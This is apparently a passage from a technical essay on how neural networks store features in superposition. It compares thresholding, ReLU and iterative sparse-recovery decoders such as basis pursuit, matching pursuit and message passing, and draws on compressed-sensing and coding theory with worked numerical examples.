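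The worst-case bias sets each feature's threshold to the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. This is too cautious for random directions, because the sum soon exceeds the score of an active feature as k grows. In the running example, the sum is about 1.1 with 10 active features and 1.4 with 13, so the decoder misses almost every active feature at a sparsity level where the midpoint threshold usually makes no errors. The worst-case bias works better for the sixteen mutually unbiased bases, where the sum is only 1/2 with 16 active features.

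Giving each feature its own threshold helps little in a random dictionary, because all features receive nearly the same amount of interference. It helps more when some features are much rarer than others. With 20 features active on average, the formula gives a threshold of 0.59 for a feature that is active on one input in 100, and 0.72 for one that is active on one input in 100,000. The higher threshold keeps false detections from far outnumbering the few true ones, but it misses the rare feature on about 2% of the inputs that contain it, compared with about 0.1% for the more common one. If the rare feature is dangerous, the cost factor c can lower its threshold.

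### What a ReLU does to the surviving scores

A hard threshold keeps the scores that pass it unchanged and sets all others to zero, as in the decoder that Genovese and colleagues studied. A ReLU with bias −τ also sets the others to zero, but it subtracts τ from every score that passes, which statisticians call soft thresholding. Both select the same features, as *A Comparison of Hamming Errors of Representative Variable Selection Methods* (2022) notes for the statistical version of this decoder, and differ only in the strengths they assign to those features.

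With a threshold of 0.64, the ReLU outputs 0.36 for an active feature with a score of 1. Multiplying the output by 1/(1 − τ), about 2.8, brings the average back to 1 but also increases the standard deviation of the random errors from 0.14 to 0.38. With a threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, the factor would be 2 and the standard deviation 0.27. The higher threshold therefore makes the rescaled strengths less accurate, although it identifies features better. Over 20 active features, the total squared error in the strengths at a threshold of 0.64 is about 8.6 for the plain ReLU, 2.9 after rescaling and 0.4 for the hard threshold.

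The factor 1/(1 − τ) is correct only if active features score 1 on average. In the earlier example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, the threshold was 6/7 and the correct factor was 7/3, not the 7 that the formula gives. The six active features raised one another's scores to about 9/7, so the outputs averaged 3/7 instead of 1/7. Rescaling also fails for a feature of strength 2. With a threshold of 0.64, its score of 2 becomes 1.36 after the ReLU and about 3.8 after rescaling.

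A network can rescale its output without an extra step, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore absorb a factor α into the model by multiplying every feature direction by √α and the bias by α. For a threshold of 0.64, the directions become about 1.67 times as long.

One advantage of the ReLU over the hard threshold is that it limits the damage from false detections. Most absent features that pass the threshold exceed it only slightly, by about 0.03 on average in this example. After rescaling, the ReLU gives such a feature a strength of about 0.08, whereas the hard threshold gives it about 0.67.

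If we need accurate strengths, we can use the threshold only to choose the features. Bajwa and colleagues do this in a second version of their algorithm. It discards the scores of the selected features and fits their strengths to h by least squares, much as solving a linear system restored the strengths in the triangle.

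## What happens when features differ in strength, occur together or come with noise?

So far, every active feature has had strength 1, the active set has been random, and h has contained only feature directions. Trained networks need not satisfy any of these assumptions. Shi and colleagues note that published guarantees that seem to conflict often just assume different feature strengths, decoders or permitted errors.

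### One strong feature among weak ones

An active feature j adds ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ to the score of feature i. For random directions this term has variance xⱼ²/d, so the total interference on an absent feature has variance

σ² = (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/d = ‖x‖²/d.

Interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features of strength 1. The table shows the effect in the running example with 13 active features, 12 of which keep strength 1. The last three columns use the threshold that separates features of strength 1 from absent ones with the fewest errors.

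| Strength of the 13th feature | False detections at τ = 1/2 | Best threshold | False detections at best threshold | Weak features missed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.59 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1,070 | 1.29 | 0.8 | 9.7 |

A threefold difference in strength between features causes few extra errors if the threshold is adjusted for it. At a tenfold difference, interference from the strong feature is so large that no threshold detects most of the weak ones without many false detections. When the strong feature is active alone, the same 900 or so absent features pass a threshold of 1/2 every time, because their directions overlap with its direction by more than 0.05.

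Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2011), in *Ranked Sparse Signal Support Detection*, put the effect into a formula for the required width. Without noise, thresholding finds the exact support with high probability in large random dictionaries if

d > 2(‖x‖²/x_min²)(√ln(n − k) + √ln k)²,

where x_min is the strength of the weakest active feature. This is the earlier formula for the best threshold with ‖x‖²/x_min² in place of k. With one feature of strength 10 and twelve of strength 1, the ratio is 112, and the required width rises from about 580 to about 5,000. Decoders that subtract strong features before looking for weak ones avoid this dependence.

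For worst-case guarantees, the strongest feature matters rather than the total. A condition from Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, reduces without noise to

x_min > (2k − 1)μx_max.

The sixteen mutually unbiased bases guarantee recovery of 16 features if all have equal strength, but only 8 if strengths can differ by a factor of two, and 2 if they can differ by a factor of ten. Ben-Haim and colleagues also simulated a decoder that keeps the k highest scores, using 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five active features whose strengths came from a normal distribution. As the noise fell towards zero, the errors of more elaborate decoders kept falling, but this decoder's error levelled off because interference from strong features remained.

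A threshold can still find the strong features. Bajwa and colleagues prove that if the threshold is proportional to ‖x‖, the decoder usually makes no false detections and finds every feature whose squared strength is far enough above the average. The universal threshold, σ√(2 ln n), behaves similarly. In the example with a feature of strength 10, it is about 1.46. It finds the strong feature and on average one of the twelve weak ones, with 0.09 false detections. A feature needs about 1.9% of the total squared strength to have an even chance of detection, so at most 52 features can have that much at once.

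### Strengths close to zero

All these conditions depend on the weakest strength. Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* states the requirement directly. Suppose interference raises absent scores to at most ε₀ and lowers active ones by at most ε₁. A valid threshold must satisfy

ε₀ < τ < x_min − ε₁,

so one exists only if ε₀ + ε₁ < x_min. To choose it, the decoder has to know a lower limit on the strength of active features.

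If the same limit ε applies to both kinds of error, ε must be below x_min/2. Substituting x_min/2 for ε in the paper's width bound gives d ≥ (8k/x_min²) ln(2n/δ) for strengths between x_min and 1. In the running example with δ = 0.1, the bound covers ten active features when all have strength 1, but only two when strengths can be as low as 1/2. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) also sets the threshold at half the minimum strength and proves that this usually works even if the decoder knows the feature directions only approximately.

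If strengths can be arbitrarily small, no positive threshold works for every input, because a feature weaker than the threshold is missed even when it is active alone. A threshold of zero would count any absent feature with slightly positive interference as active.

Changing the probe does not solve the problem. In the triangle of three directions 120° apart, a threshold can identify any two active features of strength 1. But if feature 1 has strength 1/2 and feature 2 has strength 1, feature 1 scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, the same as on an empty input. It also scores 0 if feature 3 replaces feature 2. The activation vectors of these two inputs average to zero, which is the vector of the empty input, so no linear probe can score both inputs above the empty one.

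Borobia and colleagues extend their exact limit for linear rules to feature strengths between a minimum α and 1. Lowering α can only lower the limit. A feature of strength α that is active alone is a distance α from the empty input, so the safety margin is at most α/2 and must shrink to zero as α does.

A uniform guarantee needs a gap between the strengths that count as absent and those that count as active. If a single cutoff separates them, the decoder must classify a strength just below the cutoff differently from one just above it, even though the two give almost the same activation vector.

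### Rescaling the activation vector

Many language models rescale h with RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its entries and so gives it length √d. This multiplies every score by √d/‖h‖, so the ratio of signal to interference stays the same. If a threshold τ separates the active features from the inactive ones for a given input before rescaling, τ√d/‖h‖ separates them afterwards.

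But this counterpart differs from input to input. Since ‖h‖ is typically close to ‖x‖, a feature of strength 1 has an average score of about √d/‖x‖ after rescaling. In the running example, this score is 32 when the feature is active alone, 8.9 when it is one of 13 active features of strength 1, and 3.0 when one of the other 12 has strength 10 instead. The midpoint threshold of 1/2 becomes 16, 4.4 and 1.5 in the three cases.

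The universal threshold is 4.4 on every input once the scores are rescaled. It keeps false detections rare whatever else is active, but it misses most features of strength 1 that occur alongside a feature of strength 10. Compared with a fixed threshold on the original scores, it replaces about a thousand false detections with about eleven misses. For monitoring, the misses could be worse, because a strong but irrelevant feature could hide a weak dangerous one.

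Rescaling also removes information about absolute strength. If every active feature doubles in strength, the rescaled h stays the same, so a threshold on it can test only a feature's strength relative to the rest of the input.

### Features that occur together

Co-occurrence alone does not weaken the guarantees for random dictionaries. Vompa's bound holds for any set of active features chosen without regard to the directions, even if "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same set. Co-occurrence does matter if training arranges the directions according to which features occur together, because overlaps between co-active features then no longer cancel.

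Prieto and colleagues show why training might do this. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as prepositions, appeared in Wikipedia passages. They then trained the toy model ReLU(WᵀWx + b) to compress and reconstruct these word lists. Each word was an on/off feature, so the true features were known, and their co-occurrences came from real text.

The simplest case is two features that always occur together. They can share one vector of length 1/√2. When both are active, each feature's score is 1/2 from the feature itself plus 1/2 from its partner's interference, which gives the correct value of 1. If only one is active, however, both features score 1/2, and no decoder can tell which one it is.

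More generally, suppose the lists of feature strengths vary in at most d dimensions. After subtracting averages, the best linear reconstruction is then exact, so

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + interference = xᵢ, and interference = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

The interference is now proportional to the signal instead of obscuring it. The squared lengths of the directions add up to only d, compared with n for n separate unit directions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours such arrangements. Real text satisfies the assumption only approximately, so the trained model also uses a negative bias and ReLU to remove interference that does not match the signal.

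The trained model reconstructed "Christmas" on its own with a strength of only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest, and other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The model reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in context, with R² above 0.5, but hardly at all in isolation. Context improved the reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every test passage, and the model could not reconstruct the word in unusual contexts.

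Vompa uses "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a decoder may need to recognise without the usual cues. Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has length 1 and overlaps by 0.3 with each of four winter words. A passage with all four winter words but no "Christmas" gives "Christmas" a score of 1.2, whereas "Christmas" alone scores 1. A threshold of 1.5 rejects the winter passage and still detects "Christmas" among the winter words, where it scores 2.2, but misses "Christmas" in July unless the July words add at least 0.5. A threshold below 1 would detect it in July but also in the winter passage, where it is absent. With either threshold, the decoder's output partly reflects which words usually occur together instead of which are present.

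A different probe could subtract the contribution of the winter words. Prieto and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the twelve months and obtained an R² of 0.98, although none of the months' directions were perpendicular. But that result is an average over ordinary passages, where unusual combinations are rare, so it does not show that the decoder would handle such combinations.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested sparse autoencoders on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. For example, the training data included features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The autoencoders failed on the unseen combinations. A slower decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input succeeded almost perfectly with the true feature directions, but not with the directions the autoencoders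 had learned. The failure therefore came mainly from the learned directions. In "Christmas in July", by contrast, a threshold can fail even with the true directions.

In some of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features went to the extreme of merging into a single feature. Features that tended not to occur together instead shared a small group of dimensions, which does less harm because they rarely interfere.

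### Common and rare features under one threshold

Features also differ greatly in how often they occur. A shared threshold gives common and rare features the same error rates, but detections of rare features are much less likely to be correct. With 20 active features of strength 1 in the running example, a threshold of 0.64 falsely detects a given absent feature about once in 430,000 inputs. For a feature active on one input in 100, practically every detection is correct. The share of correct detections falls to about 81% for a feature active on one input in 100,000, and to about 30% for one active on one input in a million. A higher threshold for rare features, as in the earlier calculation, corrects this.

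Training can make the difference larger because the learned directions depend on how often features occur. As Prieto and colleagues widened their model, the directions for the names of the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Words that the model could barely reconstruct still had directions close to those of words with related meanings. Such closeness is therefore poor evidence that a threshold can detect the word itself.

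### Noise

An activation vector may contain a part z that the dictionary does not describe, so that h = Wx + z. Suppose the entries of z are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The noise adds ⟨wᵢ, z⟩ to the score of feature i, and because wᵢ has length 1, this term also has standard deviation s. A wider layer reduces interference but not this term.

Vompa divides the permitted error ε into a share β for noise and a share 1 − β for interference. If each part may fail with probability δ, the conditions for normal noise and strengths up to 1 are

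d ≥ 2k ln(2n/δ)/((1 − β)²ε²) and s ≤ βε/√(2 ln(2n/δ)).

For a fixed split, the tolerated noise per coordinate is of order 1/√(log n). It falls by only about 13% when the number of features rises from 16,384 to a million.

A fixed split of the error tolerance between interference and noise is wasteful, because the two rarely reach their limits on the same score. With ε = 1/2, equal shares and a total failure probability of 10%, the running example tolerates a noise level of s = 0.048 but only two active features. Their variances add, giving σ² = ‖x‖²/d + s², so noise at this level has the same effect as ds² ≈ 2.4 more active features. Under the normal model, a threshold of 1/2 then works for up to 11 active features, compared with 13 without noise. Vompa calls this "budget borrowing", since either source of error can use whatever tolerance the other leaves.

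Replacing ‖x‖²/d with ‖x‖²/d + s² also gives the noisy version of the formula from Fletcher and colleagues. With noise, making every feature stronger helps because the signal grows relative to the noise, although interference grows with the signal. Adding dimensions helps only until noise is the main source of error. With 16,384 features of strength 1 and a threshold of 1/2, no width meets the 90% success criterion once s exceeds about 0.115.

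Noise also reduces the worst-case guarantee. The full condition from Ben-Haim and colleagues is

x_min − (2k − 1)μx_max ≥ 2s√(2(1 + a) ln n),

where a larger constant a > 0 makes failure less likely. For the sixteen mutually unbiased bases with s = 0.048, the guarantee falls from 16 active features to nine if each set must decode correctly with at least 90% probability.

These results depend on the noise being random. At s = 0.048, the noise vector in the running example has a length of about 1.5, but almost all of it is perpendicular to any given feature direction. By contrast, a disturbance of length 1/2 aimed along one feature direction can raise an absent feature to the threshold. The margin that Borobia and colleagues calculate also covers aimed disturbances, because the best linear rule stays correct under every disturbance shorter than the margin, whatever its direction.

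### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties do not fit a single direction with an on/off strength. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models. Suppose the days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we score each one along the direction for Monday. Monday scores 1, but Sunday and Tuesday score cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62, so a threshold of 1/2 detects "Sunday, Monday or Tuesday". A threshold of 0.81 isolates Monday, but interference of just 0.19 can then cause an error, compared with 0.5 for an on/off feature with a threshold of 1/2. For twelve months on a circle, the tolerance is only 0.07.

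Each day can still be a separate feature in the sense needed here. Vompa distinguishes the circle as a whole, which is not one-dimensional, from a single day, which is a point on the circle that a linear rule can separate from the other days.

Thresholding does not work for quantities that vary continuously. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. A linear probe on the network's internal vectors predicted the coordinates of cities not used to fit it, with an average R² of 0.98. The network also used these coordinates. Its accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when only the vector directions encoding the coordinates were kept, and 22% when those directions were removed. With a threshold on such a direction, we can determine only whether a city lies beyond some line on the map, so we need the scores themselves to locate it.

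To check whether any day of the week is present, a decoder can calculate the scores s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle and compare √(s₁² + s₂²) with a threshold. Without interference, this length is 1 for every day and 0 when no day is present. *Group Model Selection Using Marginal Correlations* (2012) proves that thresholding groups of directions in this way can succeed when the overlaps between groups are small enough. The interference grows with the combined strength of all the active groups.

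The group test gives more false positives than a test of a single direction, because interference in any direction within the plane increases the length. With 13 other features active in the running example, interference alone pushes the length above 1/2 about once in 19,000 inputs, compared with once in 220,000 for a single direction. A somewhat higher threshold compensates for this, but the test still does not identify the day.

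## How much more can decoders beyond a single threshold recover?

A single threshold treats interference as noise, although it comes from other active features, whose directions are known. Once a decoder has identified feature j, it can subtract xⱼwⱼ from h, which removes that feature's interference from every other score. The decoder can then compute new scores from what is left of h, called the residual.

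Suppose 40 features are active in the running example. Interference then has a standard deviation of 0.20, and even the best single threshold makes about five errors per input. A two-pass decoder can start with a higher threshold. At 0.9, it finds about 28 of the 40 features, with a false detection on only about 4% of inputs. After the decoder subtracts those 28 directions, 12 active features remain and the standard deviation falls to 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 then finds practically all of them, with false detections on about another 3% of inputs. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the residual as a fresh random sum. The features missed on the first pass are the ones whose overlaps with other active features lowered their scores, so their new scores average a little below 1.

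### Four decoders

Basis pursuit decodes all the features together. When n exceeds d, infinitely many lists of strengths x satisfy Wx = h. Finding the list with the fewest nonzero entries is intractable in general, so basis pursuit picks the list with the smallest total strength, |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|. A linear programme can find this list, which usually has few nonzero entries.

In the example of three directions at 120°, h = w₁ + w₂ when features 1 and 2 are active. Since the three directions add up to zero, every solution has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If strengths may be negative, basis pursuit gives t = −1, which wrongly explains h as feature 3 with strength −1. If strengths must be at least zero, the smallest total strength is at t = 0, which is the correct answer. With this constraint, basis pursuit also recovers strengths of 1/2 and 1 exactly, a case that no threshold on a linear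 score can handle reliably.

With noise, Wx = h no longer holds exactly, so the lasso minimises ½‖h − Wx‖² plus a penalty of λ times the total strength. Wainwright proved in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that, as d grows, the lasso switches sharply from failing to find the exact support to finding it. For random normal dictionaries with little noise, the switch happens at about 2k ln(n − k) + k + 1 dimensions.

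Orthogonal matching pursuit finds one feature at a time. It selects the feature whose score is largest in absolute value, fits the strengths of all selected features to h by least squares, and subtracts the fit from h. Then it recomputes the scores from the residual and repeats. Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved that about 2k ln(n − k) dimensions are enough as the problem grows, roughly half of what an earlier analysis required. The formula gives 388 dimensions for 20 active features out of 16,384, compared with 939 for the best single threshold.

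Matching pursuit needs fewer dimensions because its first decision is easier. A threshold needs the weakest active score to exceed the highest absent one, whereas matching pursuit only needs the strongest active score to do so, and each correct choice makes the next one easier. The saving is much larger when strengths differ. With one feature of strength 10 and twelve of strength 1, thresholding needed about 5,000 dimensions. Matching pursuit removes the strong feature first, so its formula depends only on k and gives about 250. Fletcher and colleagues also conclude that the lasso's main advantage over simple score ranking is that it can detect weak features.

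Iterative hard thresholding revises all its estimates on every pass. From a current estimate x̂, it computes

x̂ + ηWᵀ(h − Wx̂),

where η is a step size, and keeps only the k largest entries. Starting from x̂ = 0, the first pass is the decoder that reports the k highest scores. Later passes can drop a feature that an earlier pass selected by mistake, which matching pursuit cannot do.

A closely related method subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU instead of keeping k entries:

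x̂ ← ReLU(x̂ + ηWᵀ(h − Wx̂) − ηλ).

Starting from zero, its first pass is the ReLU decoder with threshold λ, scaled by η. Repeated passes with a small enough step converge to the lasso solution with nonnegative strengths. In the running example, a safe step is about 1/25, so convergence can take many passes.

Approximate message passing adds two refinements. It replaces the hard decision with an estimate of each strength given the current score, so a doubtful feature counts partially. It also adds a multiple of the previous residual to the new one:

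rₜ = h − Wx̂ₜ + cₜrₜ₋₁.

The number cₜ depends on the previous estimate. The extra term, called the Onsager correction, is needed because x̂ₜ already depends on W, so the errors in the new scores would otherwise not behave like fresh noise. Rush, Greig and Venkataramanan (2015), in *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding*, show for the codes described below that with the correction, the scores x̂ₜ + Wᵀrₜ behave like the true strengths plus independent normal noise of variance

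σₜ² = s² + ‖x − x̂ₜ‖²/d,

where s² is the noise variance. This is the earlier formula for interference, with the strengths still unexplained in place of all the strengths. Better estimates therefore mean less interference on the next pass. In experiments on general sparse recovery that Rush and colleagues cite, this kind of decoder was about as accurate as convex optimisation and much cheaper.

### Recovering every sparse input

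The best-known result about these decoders is a worst-case guarantee. As Garg and colleagues state it, basis pursuit exactly recovers every list of strengths with at most k nonzero entries, given a suitable dictionary with d of order k ln(n/k). For a single threshold, the required d grows almost as fast as k².

The guarantee needs a property of W called restricted isometry, which means that W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. For some δ below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, every vector z with at most 2k nonzero entries must satisfy

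(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The condition uses 2k because two lists with k nonzero entries each can differ in up to 2k places. If two different lists gave the same h, W would map their difference to zero, which the left inequality forbids. So h determines the list uniquely, and the limit on δ ensures that basis pursuit finds it. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* notes that the same condition keeps the error small when there is noise.

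Random dictionaries are likely to have this property when the width d is of order k ln(n/k). For any one set of 2k directions, the chance of a large distortion falls exponentially with d. The logarithm of the number of such sets is also of order k ln(n/k), so a width of that order makes it unlikely that any of them is badly distorted. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the same order from the Gaussian width, which measures how closely a random normal vector can align with some member of a set.

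Low coherence alone does not guarantee that a better decoder can recover many more features than a threshold in the worst case. In the sixteen mutually unbiased bases, we can take one basis to be the coordinate directions and another to be the columns of a Hadamard matrix divided by 32. Certain sets of 32 coordinate directions then have the same sum as 32 of the Hadamard directions. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, so none can always recover 32 active features from this dictionary, even with unlimited computation. A threshold already recovers 16, so a better decoder can at most double the worst-case limit.

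The theorem can also guarantee very little at realistic widths. In the running example, a count of the sets likely to violate the condition suggests that random directions satisfy it for two active features but not for three. The true worst-case limit of basis pursuit may be much higher but is hard to compute. Basis pursuit's advantage over a threshold is easier to see for typical inputs.

### Sparse superposition codes

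Communication engineers face the same decoding problem when they send messages over a noisy channel. *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) presented a practical decoder for sparse superposition codes, and *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C* (Joseph and Barron, 2012) gave the full analysis.

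The sender and receiver share a random dictionary of n = kM columns of length d, divided into k blocks of M columns each. To send a message, the sender chooses one column from each block, multiplies it by a fixed strength for that block, and adds up the results. Each choice carries log₂M bits, so a message sent with 16 blocks of 1,024 columns has 160 bits. The sender transmits the d entries of the sum one after another, and the channel adds independent normal noise to each. The rate of the code is the number of bits per transmitted entry, k log₂M / d.

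No code can communicate reliably above the channel's capacity, which is ½ log₂(1 + P/s²) bits per entry for signal power P and noise variance s². If P is 15 times s², the capacity is 2 bits per entry. In their earlier paper, Barron and Joseph proved that least squares decoding works at every rate below capacity. But that decoder compares the received vector with all Mᵏ codewords, which is impossible in practice.

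The practical decoder works in passes:

1. Compute the inner product of every column with the received vector, divided by the vector's length. For columns that the sender did not use, the result is close to a standard normal variable.
2. Accept every column whose result exceeds √(2 ln M) + a, where a is a small positive constant. For M = 1,024, the first term is 3.7.
3. Subtract the accepted columns, multiplied by their known strengths, and repeat the test on the residual with the remaining columns.

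The threshold is high enough to keep false detections rare, so the first pass finds only some of the columns. Each time the decoder subtracts the columns it has accepted, the remaining ones stand out more. The analysis requires on the order of ln M passes. Because the residual depends on which columns the decoder has already accepted, Joseph and Barron analyse a slightly modified decoder whose scores are easier to describe.

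If all blocks have equal strength, the decoder works at rates up to ½P/(P + s²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, this limit is about 0.68 bits, a third of capacity. Without noise, the limit corresponds to d = 2k ln(n/k). In the running example, that is about 100 active features, which is also where the best single threshold misses half of them. With more active features, the first pass finds too few of them to reduce the interference enough for the next pass.

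To reach higher rates, the sender makes the power fall exponentially from the first block to the last. Each block then stands out equally well against what remains once the decoder has removed the stronger ones. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, the first block has 16 times the power of the last, or four times its strength. The decoder then works at any fixed rate below capacity if M is large enough. The gap to capacity shrinks slowly as M grows, in proportion to 1/√(ln M), or about 1/ln M if the power levels off towards the end. To leading order, Joseph and Barron's formula gives about 82% of capacity for M = 1,024 and 86% for M = 65,536. Rush and colleagues note that the rates at practical code lengths are significantly lower than capacity.

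This decoder still gets a small fraction of the blocks wrong, so the sender adds a conventional error-correcting code to repair them. Joseph and Barron chose to allow these mistakes because guarantees based on low coherence would require d to grow with k² ln M, and the rate would then fall to zero as k grew.

Approximate message passing improves performance at practical sizes. Rush and colleagues simulated a code with 512 blocks of 1,024 columns, a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and a rate of 70% of capacity. This code uses about 3,700 dimensions for 524,288 columns. Most of the 100 runs had no errors, and more than 95% had fewer than five wrong blocks. With equal strengths, the formula 2k ln(n/k) would require about 7,100 dimensions even without noise. *Approximate message-passing decoder and capacity-achieving sparse superposition codes* (2015) reports that this type of decoder also seems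 to fall short of capacity when strengths are equal and the dictionary has no special structure.

### Where the comparison with networks fails

A network layer and a sparse superposition code share a basic equation. If the columns are random, interference is approximately normally distributed in both, even if the column entries are not. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves that codes with binomially distributed entries are reliable at rates up to capacity under that decoder.

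But the receiver has an exact copy of the dictionary, while an interpretability researcher has to estimate the feature directions. Errors in these estimates limit how much interference the decoder can remove by subtracting features. If an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, subtracting the best multiple of it still leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the feature's squared strength in the residual. After subtracting ten equally strong features this way, the remaining interference is about what two unsubtracted features would cause.

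The sender also chooses the strengths in advance and shares them with the receiver. In a network, strengths vary with the input and may not follow a pattern that suits successive subtraction. Vompa's *High-probability guarantees* reports steeply decreasing strengths in a language model, but it uses an autoencoder with an iterative encoder, which itself favours such a pattern. A network's features also don't come in blocks with exactly one active member, and the network has no outer code to correct errors.

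Finally, a receiver can easily handle the computation. Joseph and Barron describe a pipeline in which each pass has its own chip, so running many passes only delays the output by a fixed amount. For a dictionary the size of the running example's, computing the scores for one pass takes about 17 million multiplications, and computing the residual from a full list of estimates takes about as many more. A researcher can easily do this for a single activation vector, but the total computation becomes large over billions of them.

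### The gain in the running example

*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves a bound for basis pursuit with explicit constants. For one fixed list of strengths and a random normal dictionary, recovery is likely if

d ≥ 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1.

At width 1,024 with 16,384 features, the largest k that satisfies this condition is 87. However, the theorem's guaranteed success probability is close to zero when d barely meets the condition. For a 90% guarantee, k can be at most 73. The probability is over random draws of the dictionary, as in the earlier bounds that average over dictionaries.

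Both numbers are well below the actual limit. Tropp (2014), in *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements*, explains that success switches sharply at the squared Gaussian width of a certain cone, which contains the changes to x that do not increase its total strength. The formula above only bounds that width. A tighter estimate is the minimum over t of

k(1 + t²) + (n − k) · E[max(|g| − t, 0)²],

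where g is a standard normal variable. The minimum reaches 1,024 at about k = 168. Requiring strengths of at least zero replaces |g| with g and raises the limit to about 208.

| Decoder, with random directions | Active features | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, every set | 3 | Worst case, guaranteed by coherence |
| One threshold at 1/2 | 13 | Typical case, normal model |
| Best single threshold | 19 | Typical case, normal model |
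| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 52 | Typical case, formula for large problems |
| Basis pursuit, 90% guarantee | 73 | Typical case, proven lower bound |
| Basis pursuit, explicit formula | 87 | Typical case, bound without a useful success probability |
| Basis pursuit, estimated switch | about 168 | Typical case, estimate of the actual limit |

The advantage of basis pursuit over a single threshold grows with the width of the layer, d. Its bound contains ln(n/k) rather than ln n, so if the number of features per dimension stays fixed, the number of active features, k, can be a fixed share of d. At width 16,384 with sixteen features per dimension, the bound allows about 1,400 active features, compared with about 220 for the best single threshold.

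Searching every possible set of active features could do better still. Fletcher and colleagues note that without noise, the lower limit on the width for this search is close to k. But even with 16 active features, there are far too many sets to check.

### Could the next layer run such a decoder?

A single layer cannot subtract one detected feature before testing another, so for worst-case guarantees it still needs the nearly quadratic width that Garg and colleagues proved necessary.

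Several layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could decode features iteratively. Each layer adds its output to a vector that continues to the next layer. A layer could detect some features and add the negative of their directions, leaving the residual for the next layer. It would also have to store the detected features elsewhere, since the subtraction removes them from h. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement learned versions of iterative thresholding, with a fixed number of passes.

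Decoding every feature this way would take 16,384 neurons per pass in the running example, one for each feature. That is 16 times the width of h, which is 1,024, whereas the neuron layers of a transformer are often only about four times as wide as h. But a network could get much of the benefit by using a few neurons to decode only the unusually strong features. If one feature has strength 10 and twelve have strength 1, removing the strong feature alone lowers the standard deviation of the interference from 0.33 to 0.11.

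Transformers can run such algorithms, but this does not show that training produces them, and Vompa calls the connection between the theory and the workings of language models speculative. How networks decode features matters for monitoring. If they use only single thresholds, basis pursuit may find features in h that the next layer cannot use. If they decode over several layers, a monitor that applies one threshold to h may miss features that later influence the output.

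## Do networks learn such codes, and can they compute with them?

The guarantees so far apply to dictionaries that someone designed or drew at random. A trained network learns its dictionary by lowering a loss, which may not reward identifying every active feature. The effect of training is best studied in small networks with known features, where researchers can compare the learned directions with the theory.

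### Geometry in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Their simplest case had five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

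The pentagon shows why these models learn negative biases. Its neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so when a single feature of strength 1 is active, silencing its neighbours requires a bias of −0.31. Opposite pairs and triangles need no bias in this case because their overlaps are all negative.

When features were equally important, the directions often split into small groups, each in a few dimensions of its own. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

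Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. This share is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. As the features became sparser, the measured shares clustered around such fractions instead of falling smoothly.

These shapes matter less in large models. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik and colleagues (2024) studied the same model with many equally common features. The trained weights affected the loss only through their overall statistics, and each feature received nearly the same total interference. A hand-built dictionary with the same statistics but a completely different pattern of weights matched the trained models' loss. Random directions also spread interference almost evenly, so they are a reasonable stand-in for trained ones in this setting.

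### When every feature gets a direction

A network can also leave some features out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 active at once, and strengths between 0 and 2. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with directions of length close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Widening the model moved features into the first group until, at a critical width, all of them were in it. Even below that width, the model represented more features than it had dimensions.

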